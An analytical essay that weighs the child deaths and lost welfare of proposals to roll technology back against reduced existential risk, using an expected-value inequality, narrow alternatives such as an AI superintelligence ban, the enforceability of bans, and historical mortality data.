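# Weighing near-term welfare against existential risk in proposals to roll back technology

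## The proposals and the comparison they call for

A technological rollback is a deliberate return of the whole world to an earlier level of technology. A handful of writers favour one, partly because they think advanced technology could destroy humanity. Much of the same technology keeps children alive, so judging the proposal means deciding whether it would be right to accept far higher child mortality to make human extinction less likely.

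Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that leads to the most total welfare across everyone it affects, counting everyone's equally. Since nobody knows how a choice will turn out, they usually compare expected values, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives then counts for as much as saving a hundred for certain. Here they must weigh near-term welfare against existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future value. A collapse from which humanity never recovered would count, even if some people survived it.

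The sum also needs an estimate of counterfactual welfare, meaning how well people and animals would fare in the world that a choice would bring about. Neither of the two worlds to compare exists yet. The baseline is the world as it would go on without the rollback, including its future cures and weapons. The rolled-back world would differ from any past period, because its people would know that germs cause disease and would live on land that billions of people had already farmed and mined. Both sides often compare the past with the present instead, probably because statistics exist for those periods.

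### Who proposes what

The most definite plan comes from David Skrbina, a philosopher who has taught at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus. In an interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, he proposed returning to the technology of around the year 1200 over about a century. He calls this early Renaissance technology, though most historians would date the Renaissance later. On his account, 1200 is roughly the last point at which people were still in charge. Dave Seng's 2016 review of Skrbina's book *The Metaphysics of Technology* describes two phases of technological history. In the first, which began with fire and simple tools and ended around 1200, tools served human purposes. In the second, which is still incomplete, intelligent computers, nanomachines and engineered organisms come to serve their own purposes, and humans become their raw material.

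Skrbina calls the programme "creative reconstruction". *Creative Reconstruction of the Technological Society* describes a slow, steady retraction of modern technology that would keep whatever is truly valuable in life. Skrbina told Hsu that countries would have to agree on it globally, withdraw technologies step by step, verify each other's progress and penalise those who refused, much as in nuclear disarmament. He left the details to others, and he doubts that anything will start without a catastrophe that kills a very large number of people. The plan is also in tension with the theory behind it. Seng lists unstoppability among the properties that Skrbina ascribes to technology, and it is hard to see how governments could spend a century reversing something unstoppable.

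Ted Kaczynski wanted a faster and more violent end to industrial society. He murdered three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), Ole Martin Moen reconstructs Kaczynski's argument in order to criticise it. On Moen's account, Kaczynski argued that humans evolved to live in small groups in wild nature, but industrial society exposes them to threats they can neither fight nor flee. People then pursue wealth or research results as substitutes for the real struggles they have lost, and the substitutes never satisfy them. Each new technology seems worth adopting when it arrives (few people would refuse a genetic technique that removes a hereditary disease), but together these technologies remake human life. Groups that hold back lose out to groups that do not, so reform fails. Kaczynski thought that either intelligent machines would wipe out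 humanity or people would live on like domestic animals, in the comfort of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. To avoid both outcomes, he wanted a return to technology that a small community can maintain without outside help, such as water wheels and blacksmithing. He admitted that the change would cause a great deal of suffering, and he thought even death better than a long, purposeless life. Skrbina told Hsu that Kaczynski never advocates violence in his writings, but Moen cites passages in which he does.

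Physicist Tom Murphy's proposal goes back furthest, to hunting and gathering. In *Accepting Loss as Fair*, a post on his blog Do the Math, he argues that if half of all infants must die for humans and millions of other species to endure, then that loss must be worth accepting. He writes "infant mortality", but he also writes that roughly half survive to adulthood, so the figure must cover deaths before about age 15, not only those before age 1.

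Murphy told a reader that he expects modern capabilities to slip away without any plan and wants to prepare later generations to accept this, so he is not quite proposing a rollback. He grants that any parent would say yes to treatment for their own baby, whatever it did to other species, and that something would be wrong with a parent who did not. But he disputes that low child mortality is reason enough to go on defending modern life as a whole.

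A milder proposal came from a participant on the discussion forum LessWrong, who asked for technical progress to be moderated rather than stopped, arguing that existential risk now outweighs the benefits. An opponent had objected that they were a breech baby and would have died at birth a hundred years earlier. The participant answered that one person's benefit does not make the present pace any less dangerous for society as a whole. That is true, but a great many people have similar stories, and the case for moderation has to outweigh the benefits to all of them together.

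Most of these writers are not utilitarians. Murphy's main concern is ecological. He weighs child deaths against a mass extinction of species, with human survival as one part of that concern. A utilitarian counts the welfare of individual animals but gives no separate weight to the continuation of a species, so a utilitarian assessment leaves out some of what Murphy cares about most. Skrbina discusses utilitarian trade-offs when Hsu raises them, but he relies more on dignity, nature and the burden of proof. Kaczynski, as Moen complains, never states his ethical standard, and readers could take him to value naturalness, struggle, freedom or fulfilment. Anyone assessing these proposals on utilitarian grounds therefore has to supply most of the reasons for them.

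### Murphy's case for accepting child deaths

Murphy wrote his post after an online seminar with David Murphy, who disagrees with him on most of this. David Murphy had shown a graph on which child mortality falls from about half in hunter-gatherer societies to a few per cent today, and asked, in effect, how anyone could think this decline was not worth the ecological damage.

Murphy replies in Do the Math that the benefit can't be separated from the system that produces it. Almost eliminating infant death takes neonatal wards, advanced drugs and scanners. Those require mines, large flows of energy and global supply chains, and the same system is driving a sixth mass extinction. Hunter-gatherers, he argues, lived for a few million years without starting one. That claim oversimplifies, since many researchers blame human hunters for at least part of the loss of mammoths and other large animals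 at the end of the last ice age. Murphy thinks the connections are too tangled for anyone to trace, so he trusts the track record of whole ways of life over any design for a new one.

The main killers of infants include respiratory infections, diarrhoea, malaria and complications of birth. Hygiene, basic medicines and vaccines would prevent many of these deaths, and one of Murphy's readers guessed that they could bring infant mortality below 5% with only a modest ecological footprint. Expensive technology is needed to get from there to below 1%. If that is right, Murphy's example of neonatal wards helps explain why the last few percentage points of the reduction are expensive, but it has little bearing on the first forty.

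Murphy answered that there is no evidence that vaccines, or any medicines beyond herbs, can exist in an ecologically sound way of life. The reader responded with an extreme case: 8 million hunter-gatherers who keep modern knowledge and make a small supply of vaccines. They would have a thousandth of today's population and perhaps a hundred-thousandth of today's footprint per person, so their total impact would be about 100 million times smaller. Murphy found the scenario absurd but granted that this intuition proved nothing. Another reader objected more concretely that vaccine makers need refined minerals, energy, buildings and trained specialists, that the rest of the community has to feed those specialists, and that a band that moves on when food runs short cannot take a factory along. The first reader replied that nobody's intuitions about human life in 10,000 years have had feedback from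 experience, and asked for even a rough model.

Nobody produced the model. The practical objections to a vaccine industry among foragers are strong, but they don't rule out a farming society with clean water, soap and a few vaccines. Murphy's argument holds only if that society is unsustainable too. He bases that claim on agriculture's record over 10,000 years, which is a reason to worry about wildlife and soils but a much weaker reason to expect human extinction.

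Murphy also argues that child mortality itself has benefits, and this is the weakest part of his case. He starts with chickadees, which lay about six eggs a year. If every chick survived, he calculates, the population would grow by a factor of 3.8 each year and outweigh all other life on Earth within a couple of decades. The arithmetic holds only if the birds keep laying as many eggs. Humans have fewer children when fewer die, and Murphy concedes in a reply that this is now happening. A population can hold steady, with a similar ecological load, at about four births per woman and two deaths in childhood or at about two births and almost no childhood deaths.

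He next suggests that when half of all children die, each living child is twice as valuable, and feels it. He points to research on hunter-gatherers, whose children get abundant attention from a large clan of several generations. But the clan could explain the attention by itself. Another of his readers pointed out that child mortality was also high during the Industrial Revolution, when families sent the survivors to work in horrible conditions. Small modern families can also give one or two children a great deal of care. Even if the claim is taken literally, fifty survivors at double value only equal a hundred at single value, before counting the pain of the dying children or the grief of their parents.

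The last compensation is genetic. Murphy fears that without natural selection harmful mutations will build up until they threaten basic viability, and he wonders whether the recent rise of unusual diseases is an early sign. Geneticists do take such a build-up seriously as a long-run question, but it falls well short of justifying accepting the deaths of half of all children. Murphy offers no measurement, and his examples, French bulldogs and grafted apples, come from deliberate breeding for odd traits, not from an absence of selection. The reader who raised vaccines also pointed out that malaria kills only about 0.3% of the people it infects, and inferred that who dies depends much more on exposure and treatment than on inborn fitness. That inference goes a little too far, because malaria has clearly affected human genes. The best-known example is the sickle-cell variant, which protects people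 with one copy and makes people with two copies seriously ill. So infections do select, but for resistance to the particular infection, sometimes at the expense of general health.

### Judging both worlds by one standard

Moen's main objection to Kaczynski is that he applies a double standard. Kaczynski lists the harms of technology at length but leaves out its benefits, such as a global life expectancy at birth that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen suspects that this is more than selective emphasis. Kaczynski concedes that "primitive man" was powerless against disease but adds that such a man can accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not do the same with their troubles. Kaczynski's only answer is that disease is part of the nature of things and nobody's fault, whereas technology imposes its problems on people.

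That distinction matters for blame, but not for how bad a life is for the person living it, which is what Kaczynski claimed to be comparing. Moen finds the same bias throughout. Kaczynski worries that people depend on power plants that may fail, but not that they once depended on rain that might not come. He worries about bureaucratic oppression but not tribal oppression. When the comparison is made this way, humanity has nothing to lose by destroying industrial society, and the conclusion follows almost regardless of the facts.

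The charge also applies in part to the other two. Murphy says we should grieve every lost baby, so he does not treat the deaths as harmless. But he also calls them a tribute that every living being pays, and he offers no such consolation for the deaths that modern life causes. A reader asked him whether early humans accepted infant death out of wisdom or because they had no choice. If they had no choice, their acceptance is weak evidence of how much they suffered.

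Skrbina's unevenness shows in his interview with Hsu. He cited ancient Athens as proof that high culture needs very little technology. When Hsu brought up Athenian slavery, Skrbina called it incidental to that society and added that many people today are wage slaves.

Hsu also asked him the utilitarian question of whether people would be better off overall, even if a child died of whooping cough at age five. Skrbina argued that technology itself has produced many modern ills, such as drug-resistant infections, obesity and psychological disorders, and that a simpler system would resolve many of them, though other ills would return. He said it "remains to be seen" whether the result would be a net gain or a net loss. He then placed the burden of proof on those who want to continue with advanced technology.

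A burden of proof can tell people what to do while they wait for evidence, but it cannot replace the estimate, and it is odd to place it entirely on one side when the proposal would bring back whooping cough. Skrbina came closest to a calculation when one of the hosts cited the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has fallen and people live longer. Skrbina replied that total death and suffering must have risen, because there are ten to twenty times as many people as in 1200. A utilitarian calculation would also count everything good in the additional people's lives, which his reply leaves out.

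Technology may still be dangerous. Moen accepts that nobody can predict where it leads, and that competition pushes groups to adopt new tools before anyone can regulate them. He notes that thinkers whose views are far from Kaczynski's share these worries, including the computer scientist Bill Joy and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. He writes that Bostrom and Savulescu recommend research on existential risk, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation, and that Savulescu also recommends the moral enhancement of human beings. Moen also rejects Kaczynski's claim that only two futures are possible, which is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's own insistence that no society can predict its development.

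### Welfare, survival and the future in one inequality

An even-handed comparison has to put the dead children and the avoided extinctions into the same sum. Let *W* be the welfare of everyone alive during the next century, *p* the probability that humanity survives the century, and *V* the value of the future after it, given survival. The expected value of a choice is then *W* + *pV*. Write 0 for the baseline world and 1 for the rolled-back world, and the rollback is better if

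W₁ + p₁V₁ > W₀ + p₀V₀

The usual argument for giving up technology to avoid extinction lets only *p* rise. A more careful version also admits that *W* falls. Both tend to treat *V* as a fixed prize that humanity either collects or loses. The difference that the rollback makes to the future after the century has two parts:

p₁V₁ − p₀V₀ = (p₁ − p₀)V₀ + p₁(V₁ − V₀)

The first term is the increased chance of reaching the future the baseline world would have had. The second is the change in what the survivors get, which can easily be negative. The numbers below are purely illustrative and use the welfare of the baseline century as the unit.

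| | Baseline | Rollback, future unchanged | Rollback, poorer future |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| p | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| V | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| W + pV | 81 | 95.4 | 76.4 |

The rollback wins easily if the future's value is unchanged, even though it destroys more than half of the century's welfare. It loses if the rolled-back future is worth a fifth less. The break-even value of V₁ is just under 85. The result also depends on the size of *V*. With *V* at 2 in both worlds, the baseline wins by 2.6 to 2.3 because the first century's losses are no longer small compared with the future's value.

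Besides child deaths, *W* includes hunger, untreated pain, the grief of parents, and any gain in peace of mind of the kind Skrbina expects. It also depends on population size. Skrbina told Hsu that about 400 million people lived in 1200, against nearly 8 billion now. If the rolled-back world could feed only that many, total welfare would drop steeply even if each life went as well as before, and whether the population shrank through fewer births or more deaths would matter enormously to the people living through it.

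A rollback could raise or lower *p*, because it removes defences along with dangerous tools. The transition could also be dangerous. Hsu asked what would happen if most countries had given up their satellites while a determined group in North Korea still remembered how to build missiles. Skrbina's timetable fills the whole century that *p* covers, so some of the dangerous technology would be around for much of it. A large part of any gain in safety would come after that century and so be counted in *V*.

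*V* depends on how many people live after the century, how well, and for how long. It falls if a simpler society stays small and poor or cannot protect itself against natural disasters, and it rises if that society lasts longer. A permanent rollback that left humanity with only a small fraction of its potential might itself fit the definition of an existential catastrophe. To avoid counting that loss twice, *p* covers only survival, and *V* includes any loss of potential.

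Redevelopment, the recovery of abandoned technology, also belongs in *V*. Hsu doubted that a lack of fossil fuels would prevent it, since people can fire blast furnaces with wood. Skrbina answered that rebuilding would take centuries and that the people of that time would have to handle it. He said "We can't worry about" people living 500 years from now when the next 50 years are the problem. But someone who gives up a large part of *W* for the sake of human survival is relying on those future people to make the sacrifice worthwhile.

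## Stating the rollback, the baseline and the narrower alternatives

The inequality compares two definite worlds, and "reversing technology" is too vague to define one. Supporters of a rollback first have to specify the target level of technology, which technologies to remove, how fast to remove them, how long the prohibition lasts and who enforces it, and what knowledge people keep. Skrbina, Kaczynski and Murphy each settled only some of these.

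### Five choices that define a rollback

The target level makes the most difference. Skrbina chose the year 1200 and Murphy chose foraging, but someone with milder views could choose 2010, 1924 or 1750.

| Target | Medicine people had at the time | Dangerous technology that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Nearly all of today's vaccines and antibiotics | Nuclear weapons and much of modern genetic engineering |
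| 1924 | Insulin and some vaccines, but no antibiotics | Poison gas, bombers and the industry behind them |
| 1750 | Smallpox inoculation, and cinchona bark for malaria | Cannon and warships |
| Foraging | Herbs and care by relatives | Almost none that could threaten the whole world |

A return to 2010 would undo the recent advances in artificial intelligence with a fairly small loss of medical progress, but it would leave thousands of nuclear weapons in place. A return to 1924 would remove both nuclear weapons and antibiotics. That year, US President Calvin Coolidge's 16-year-old son died of an infected blister. The choice of target year therefore changes almost every later estimate, including how many children die, how many people the land can feed and how much existential risk the rollback removes.

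A rollback could remove everything invented after the target date or only part of it. Skrbina wants to keep whatever is truly valuable, but valuable things depend on less obviously valuable ones, as the dispute over vaccines for hunter-gatherers showed. The choice of which technologies to keep affects child mortality and everyday welfare, and determines which defences against pandemics and famine survive.

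The speed of a rollback determines how many people die in the transition. If the world gave up synthetic fertiliser within a year, a large part of its population would starve, whereas over a century the population could shrink through fewer births. But a slow rollback leaves dangerous technology in place for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate (the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given survival so far) is 0.2% in the baseline world and 0.02% after the rollback. The risk over a century would then be about 18% in the baseline world and 2% with an instant rollback. If the hazard rate instead fell evenly over the hundred years, the risk would be about 10%, so the gradual rollback would achieve only about half of the instant one's reduction in risk over that century.

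A prohibition could last fifty years or for ever. A temporary one mostly postpones the dangers, unless people use the time to prepare for them. A permanent one gives up whatever later technology would have added to *V*. The enforcer could be a group of states bound by treaty, a world government, or just the neighbours in a small community. Duration and enforcement affect how much risk the rollback removes in the long run and how free people are while it lasts.

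The last choice is what knowledge people keep. Handwashing, boiled water and a solution of sugar and salt for children with diarrhoea need little industry, so medical knowledge could save many children even with the tools of 1750. But the libraries that preserved it would also help anyone who wanted to rebuild the lost technology. Keeping knowledge therefore lowers the estimate of child deaths and shortens the likely time to redevelopment.

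Knowledge can also be lost when people stop using it. Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008), in *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times*, modelled an economy in which a temporary fall in population or productivity makes some techniques unprofitable. People stop using those techniques and don't teach them to their children, so the economy has fewer techniques even after the shock has passed. The model probably overstates how much knowledge would be lost in a world with many printed books, but written instructions are a poor substitute for practical experience in skills such as surgery.

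### A moving baseline

The baseline world will keep changing. Infant and child deaths are still becoming rarer worldwide, and Muir (2026), in *Occasional reason to be cheerful*, thinks it almost certain that this will continue. If a rollback took a century, we would have to compare its result with a world that has the medicine of the 2120s.

Further improvement in the baseline world hardly changes the argument about a deep rollback. According to Do the Math, David Murphy's graph put child mortality (probably deaths before about age 15) at 27% in 1950, 4.3% in 2020 and 0.3% in the safest countries today. If the whole baseline world eventually reached 0.3% while a foraging world went back to 50%, child mortality would be 49.7 percentage points higher under the rollback, compared with 45.7 points higher if the baseline stayed at the 2020 rate.

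The moving baseline matters much more for a halt, which would keep technology at its present level, than for a rollback. A halt loses nothing relative to today's world, but it loses all the progress it prevents relative to a moving baseline. Even so, the safest countries reached child mortality of 0.3% with existing technology, so a world under a halt could in principle avoid most of the remaining child deaths by spreading clean water, vaccines and decent hospitals. It would mainly give up future treatments for diseases that nobody can yet cure, many of them diseases of old age.

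The dangers also change over time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. A scenario is not evidence for its own dates, but if this one is even roughly right, Skrbina's century of gradual withdrawal would be too slow to prevent the danger that many people now fear most, unless AI were withdrawn first.

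The baseline also includes the laws and treaties that governments would adopt without a rollback. If governments would restrict the most dangerous technologies anyway, removing those dangers should not count as a benefit of the rollback.

### Narrower ways to reduce the same risk

A halt is the simplest alternative to describe, but it would leave existing nuclear weapons in place and stop work on new defences. Other proposals are meant to slow only the technologies that could do the most damage.

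Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to ban only advanced AI. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, a claim that many AI researchers reject. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book, argues that a ban on research into more advanced AI could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars in use. Yudkowsky and Soares would also allow medical AI, with oversight, as long as it wasn't dangerously general. The better inspectors could tell whether anyone was using AI chips to build more capable systems, the more other AI work the ban could allow.

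Neither of them is hostile to technology in general. They think the US Food and Drug Administration causes far more deaths by delaying good drugs than it prevents by stopping bad ones. They answer the fear that a ban would slow progress too much by recommending building more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments on making people healthier.

Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* illustrates the provisions governments might need, though they admit they are not well versed in international law. A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is based on the worry that today's training methods do not produce AI agents that people could trust with the power to disempower humanity. Under that agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of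 AI training, tracks AI chips and bans research towards superintelligence. People could keep using safe, current AI applications.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through what it calls a "verified slowdown", agreed between the United States and China. As Axios' *First look* describes the plan, companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly over perhaps a decade, instead of racing each other in secret. They would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that outsiders could check their work. The delay would give researchers and governments more time to deal with loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment.

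The plan is almost the opposite of a rollback in its economic effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which average real wealth grows about two-hundredfold during the 2030s, even with the slowdown.

Differential technological development, a broader strategy that Bostrom named in 2002, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, stresses that the order of inventions can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact.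 And if space rockets had preceded nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements beyond Earth before anyone could fight a nuclear war.

Protective technology can make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it or replace it. Carbon capture, for example, reduces a fossil-fuel power plant's emissions without closing the plant. A rollback eventually rules out this strategy because it removes protective technology too.

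However, it can be very hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. He also quotes a 2002 passage in which Bostrom named superintelligence as a technology worth promoting because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. If informed opinion can reverse in about twenty years, governments that follow this strategy will sometimes speed up the wrong technologies. A rollback avoids that error only by treating nearly every technology as dangerous, including ones like antibiotics that certainly are not.

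### Crediting a rollback only with what it adds

These alternatives change how much credit a rollback deserves. Suppose, again for illustration, that the baseline world faces a 10% risk of existential catastrophe this century. A narrow restriction removes 7 of those 10 percentage points and does little harm, while a rollback removes 9. The rollback should get credit for only the last 2 points, because the restriction would remove the other 7 without it. But nearly all of the rollback's harm should count against it, because the restriction would do so little.

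In the notation of the first section, write N for the narrow restriction and R for the rollback. If both leave the value of the future at *V*, the rollback is better only if

(p_R − p_N)V > W_N − W_R

Suppose the restriction reduces the baseline century's welfare by 2% and the rollback reduces it by 60%. The rollback is then better than the baseline when *V* is more than about 7 times that century's welfare (0.60/0.09), and better than the restriction when *V* is more than 29 times that welfare (0.58/0.02).

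So the test makes a rollback harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. Someone who values the future at thousands of centuries like this one would still accept a rollback's losses for the last 2 points, as long as the rollback did not also make the future worse.

The test also assumes that the restriction would work. If it had only an even chance of working, it would remove 3.5 points on average, and a rollback that was certain to succeed would get credit for 5.5. But no rollback is certain to succeed. It would need the same governments to agree to far more, and governments that couldn't agree to stop training larger AI models would probably not agree to give up electricity. Most versions of a rollback would also have to include the restriction on AI.

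A fair comparison should also consider several narrow restrictions together. Controls on the most dangerous pathogen research might remove part of the 3 points that an AI ban leaves, which would further reduce the rollback's share.

### Von Neumann's objection and the record of bans

Narrow restrictions make sense only if governments can separate dangerous technologies from useful ones. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that they cannot, because the techniques that create the danger are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. He thought technology and science were so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would suffice in the long run. Officials had never managed to keep military science apart from open science for more than about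 five years, and he expected any line between useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within a decade.

Competition would make this worse. A country that broke a ban would gain an advantage over those that kept it, so someone would have to enforce the ban everywhere. But von Neumann thought that any authority strong enough to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. Like Skrbina, he also doubted that people would accept prohibition unless the disasters they feared had already happened. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" instead of a cure.

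Like von Neumann, Murphy thinks that the good and bad parts of technology are inseparable, but he concludes that nearly all of it must go, whereas von Neumann concluded that prohibition would fail. Both conclusions depend on the parts being inseparable in almost every technology, and the historical record is more mixed.

One of von Neumann's own examples has so far not turned out as he expected. He predicted climate intervention within a few decades and was sure that states would exploit it once they could. An international convention prohibited hostile modification of the environment in 1977, and Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. This is a weak test of whether states will exploit a technology once they can, because the early techniques never worked well. Chemical weapons are a better test. States have used them since they were banned, but Sandberg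 judges that they could be far more widespread without the ban.

On the other side, he cites the American attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, which failed largely because code was so easy to copy. Decades of global effort have not stopped the production of recreational drugs either.

Sandberg infers from cases like these that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when the incentives to get it are strong and when many parties are involved. Training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which makes a ban more feasible, but several companies and governments badly want the results. A rollback to 1750 does much worse by these standards, because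 almost everyone wants antibiotics and electric light, and a small workshop can build a generator.

Nielsen adds that a ban need not be perfect to be useful. The locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from them. He thinks that public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. *Can a technology really be stopped?* lists many other things that American governments regulate, including hair styling. These examples show that governments can slow a technology down, but they do little to show that governments can keep one from existing anywhere in the world.

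Even if von Neumann was right that such barriers give way within a decade, the AI Futures Project wants only a decade. His objection is stronger against a ban that has to last for centuries. Nielsen's comparison with locks also fails for a technology so destructive that a single breach would be fatal, a problem Bostrom had already pointed out in 2002.

Sandberg is pessimistic about the long run for a related reason. He discusses Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. None of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective. If the conjecture is even roughly true, he expects that someone will eventually develop a deadly technology that needs little equipment, even if it is illegal. This is the most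 serious case for a rollback, because under the conjecture only a general end to development could prevent that.

### Enforcement in a vulnerable world

Bostrom developed this worry in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and no institution can reliably stop states from doing them.

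Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts more than a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction is unlikely.

Nuclear weapons show how much may depend on luck. They require rare materials and expensive plants, but as Sandberg says, nobody could have known in advance that household ingredients would not be enough. If they had been, a government would have had to watch every kitchen. Bostrom describes how such policing might work. Everyone would wear a device that records continuously, AI would search the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would intervene when it found something. He offers this as a reason to value stronger policing and global governance, but does not claim that the scheme would be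 desirable overall.

A rollback is supposed to make this surveillance unnecessary by removing the dangerous tools. But a lasting one would need inspectors with cameras, satellites, fast transport and weapons good enough to defeat anyone who rebuilt an industry. Some of the risk that the rollback removed comes back whether or not the inspectors keep these tools. If they keep them, part of the world has not rolled back, and the people who control it have unmatched power over everyone else. They might use that power to kill opponents or to block harmless improvements that threatened their position. If the inspectors give up their tools too, they will probably miss a foundry in a remote valley.

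Individual states would also have reasons to cheat. Suppose that a government would gain *G* if its forbidden project succeeded and lose *L* if it ended in disaster, and that it puts the probability of disaster at *r*. In expectation, it gains from defecting when

(1 − r)G > rL

If a disaster would do four times as much harm as success would do good, the government is tempted whenever it puts *r* below 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to remove the temptation by persuading governments that *r* is close to 1 for superintelligence, since nobody can use a machine that kills everyone. If governments came to believe this, they would mostly keep to an AI ban without outside enforcement. This could not work for a general rollback, because a state that secretly made antibiotics or tractors would run almost no risk from the technology itself.

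Even a short, narrow agreement could fail. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven possible problems with the AI Futures Project's plan, starting with the treaty falling through and verification research proving harder than expected. A longer agreement has more time to fail. If the chance of collapse were 1% each year, for example, a ten-year agreement would have about a 90% chance of lasting its term, and a hundred-year agreement would have about a 37% chance.

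Cheating also brings a greater advantage the further a prohibition rolls technology back. A secret stock of 100,000 AI chips would bring little advantage if rivals openly ran millions of them, but it might be decisive if all the others had been dismantled. A single machine-gun factory might be decisive in a world that had returned to the technology of 1750.

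## Counting the deaths and disease a rollback would cause

Much of *W*, the welfare of everyone alive during the next century, is hard to measure, but demographers can count deaths fairly well. They have good figures for many countries today and usable ones for a few dozen past societies. Choosing which figures would apply after a rollback is harder, because people would have the tools of 1750, or of foragers, but also a great deal of knowledge that nobody had in 1750.

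### Deaths before age 1 and deaths before adulthood

Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected 20 mortality estimates for hunter-gatherers and 43 for historical populations. On average, about 27% of babies died before their first birthday and about 47.5% of children died before puberty, which is the figure Murphy gives as "half."

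Foragers and farmers lost children at almost the same rates. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), which draws on the same collection, gives 26.8% before age 1 and 48.8% before puberty for the hunter-gatherers alone. In Sweden, which set up the first national statistical office in 1749, 40% of children died before age 15 between 1750 and 1780. The figure was about 45% in France and about half in Bavaria. If people lost modern medical knowledge along with the tools, a return to 1750 would therefore save few more children than Murphy's foraging.

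These rates could be wrong in either direction. Volk and Atkinson think the true historical rates were probably higher, because many societies kept no record of babies who died soon after birth and small bones decay quickly. Couples commonly had far more than four children, yet the world's population grew by only about 0.04% a year before 1700, which is possible only if a large share of children died before having children of their own. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) found a lower rate. It used only recent groups with good records of actual deaths, and 43% of hunter-gatherer children in those groups died before age 15. A range of 40% to 50% covers most of the evidence.

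Today about 4% of children die before age 15, and in Niger, the worst-off country, 15% do. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) gives 4.9 million deaths before age 5 in 2024, or 37.4 per 1,000 live births, which implies about 131 million births.

According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), infections cause 43% of deaths before age 5 worldwide, 54% in sub-Saharan Africa and 9% in Europe and Northern America. Premature birth, injury or lack of oxygen during birth, and congenital conditions account for another 35%. These shares describe the deaths that remain after a century of prevention, so they can't be used to predict which deaths a rollback would bring back. Measles, for example, kills relatively few children now because most are vaccinated against it.

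### Adults and mothers

Life expectancy at birth was between 21 and 37 years in the hunter-gatherer groups Gurven and Kaplan studied and 34 in Sweden in the 1750s. It is about 73 worldwide today. The earlier averages are low mostly because many children died. In the pre-industrial populations with the best data, adults most commonly died at about 72, and hunter-gatherers who reached 45 could expect about 20 more years. But only 64% of hunter-gatherers who reached 15 also reached 45, and just over a third of newborns lived that long.

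Illness caused more than half of the deaths in every group Gurven and Kaplan examined except the Ache of Paraguay before outside contact, among whom infanticide and homicide were common. They also found that hunter-gatherers' risk of death, compared with that of Americans in 2002, was over 30 times as high in infancy, over 100 times as high in early childhood and about five times as high at age 50.

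Childbirth was dangerous too. In mid-eighteenth-century Sweden, about 900 mothers died for every 100,000 births, compared with about 200 worldwide today. At the Swedish rate, a woman who gave birth six times had about a 5% chance of dying from childbirth. By 1900 the rate in Sweden had fallen below 300, after trained midwives and antiseptic methods had spread but decades before antibiotics.

### What retained knowledge could preserve

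Mortality had already fallen a long way by the time antibiotics came into general use in the 1940s. American life expectancy rose by more than 20 years between 1900 and 1950, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. *Control of infectious diseases* (1999), from the US Centers for Disease Control's weekly bulletin, puts the rise over the whole century at 29.2 years, so most of the gain came in the first half. In England and Wales, one baby in six still died before age 1 in the late nineteenth century, according to *Infants at Risk*, from the Office of Health Economics. The Population Reference Bureau (2002) puts the American figure around the First World War at one in ten.

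One of Murphy's readers claimed on Do the Math that people with modern hygiene, diet and climate control could give up medical care around birth and see only a small rise in infant mortality. History partly supports this, since better hygiene and food clearly did a lot to reduce infant deaths. But a death rate of one baby in ten is still about four times the present world rate.

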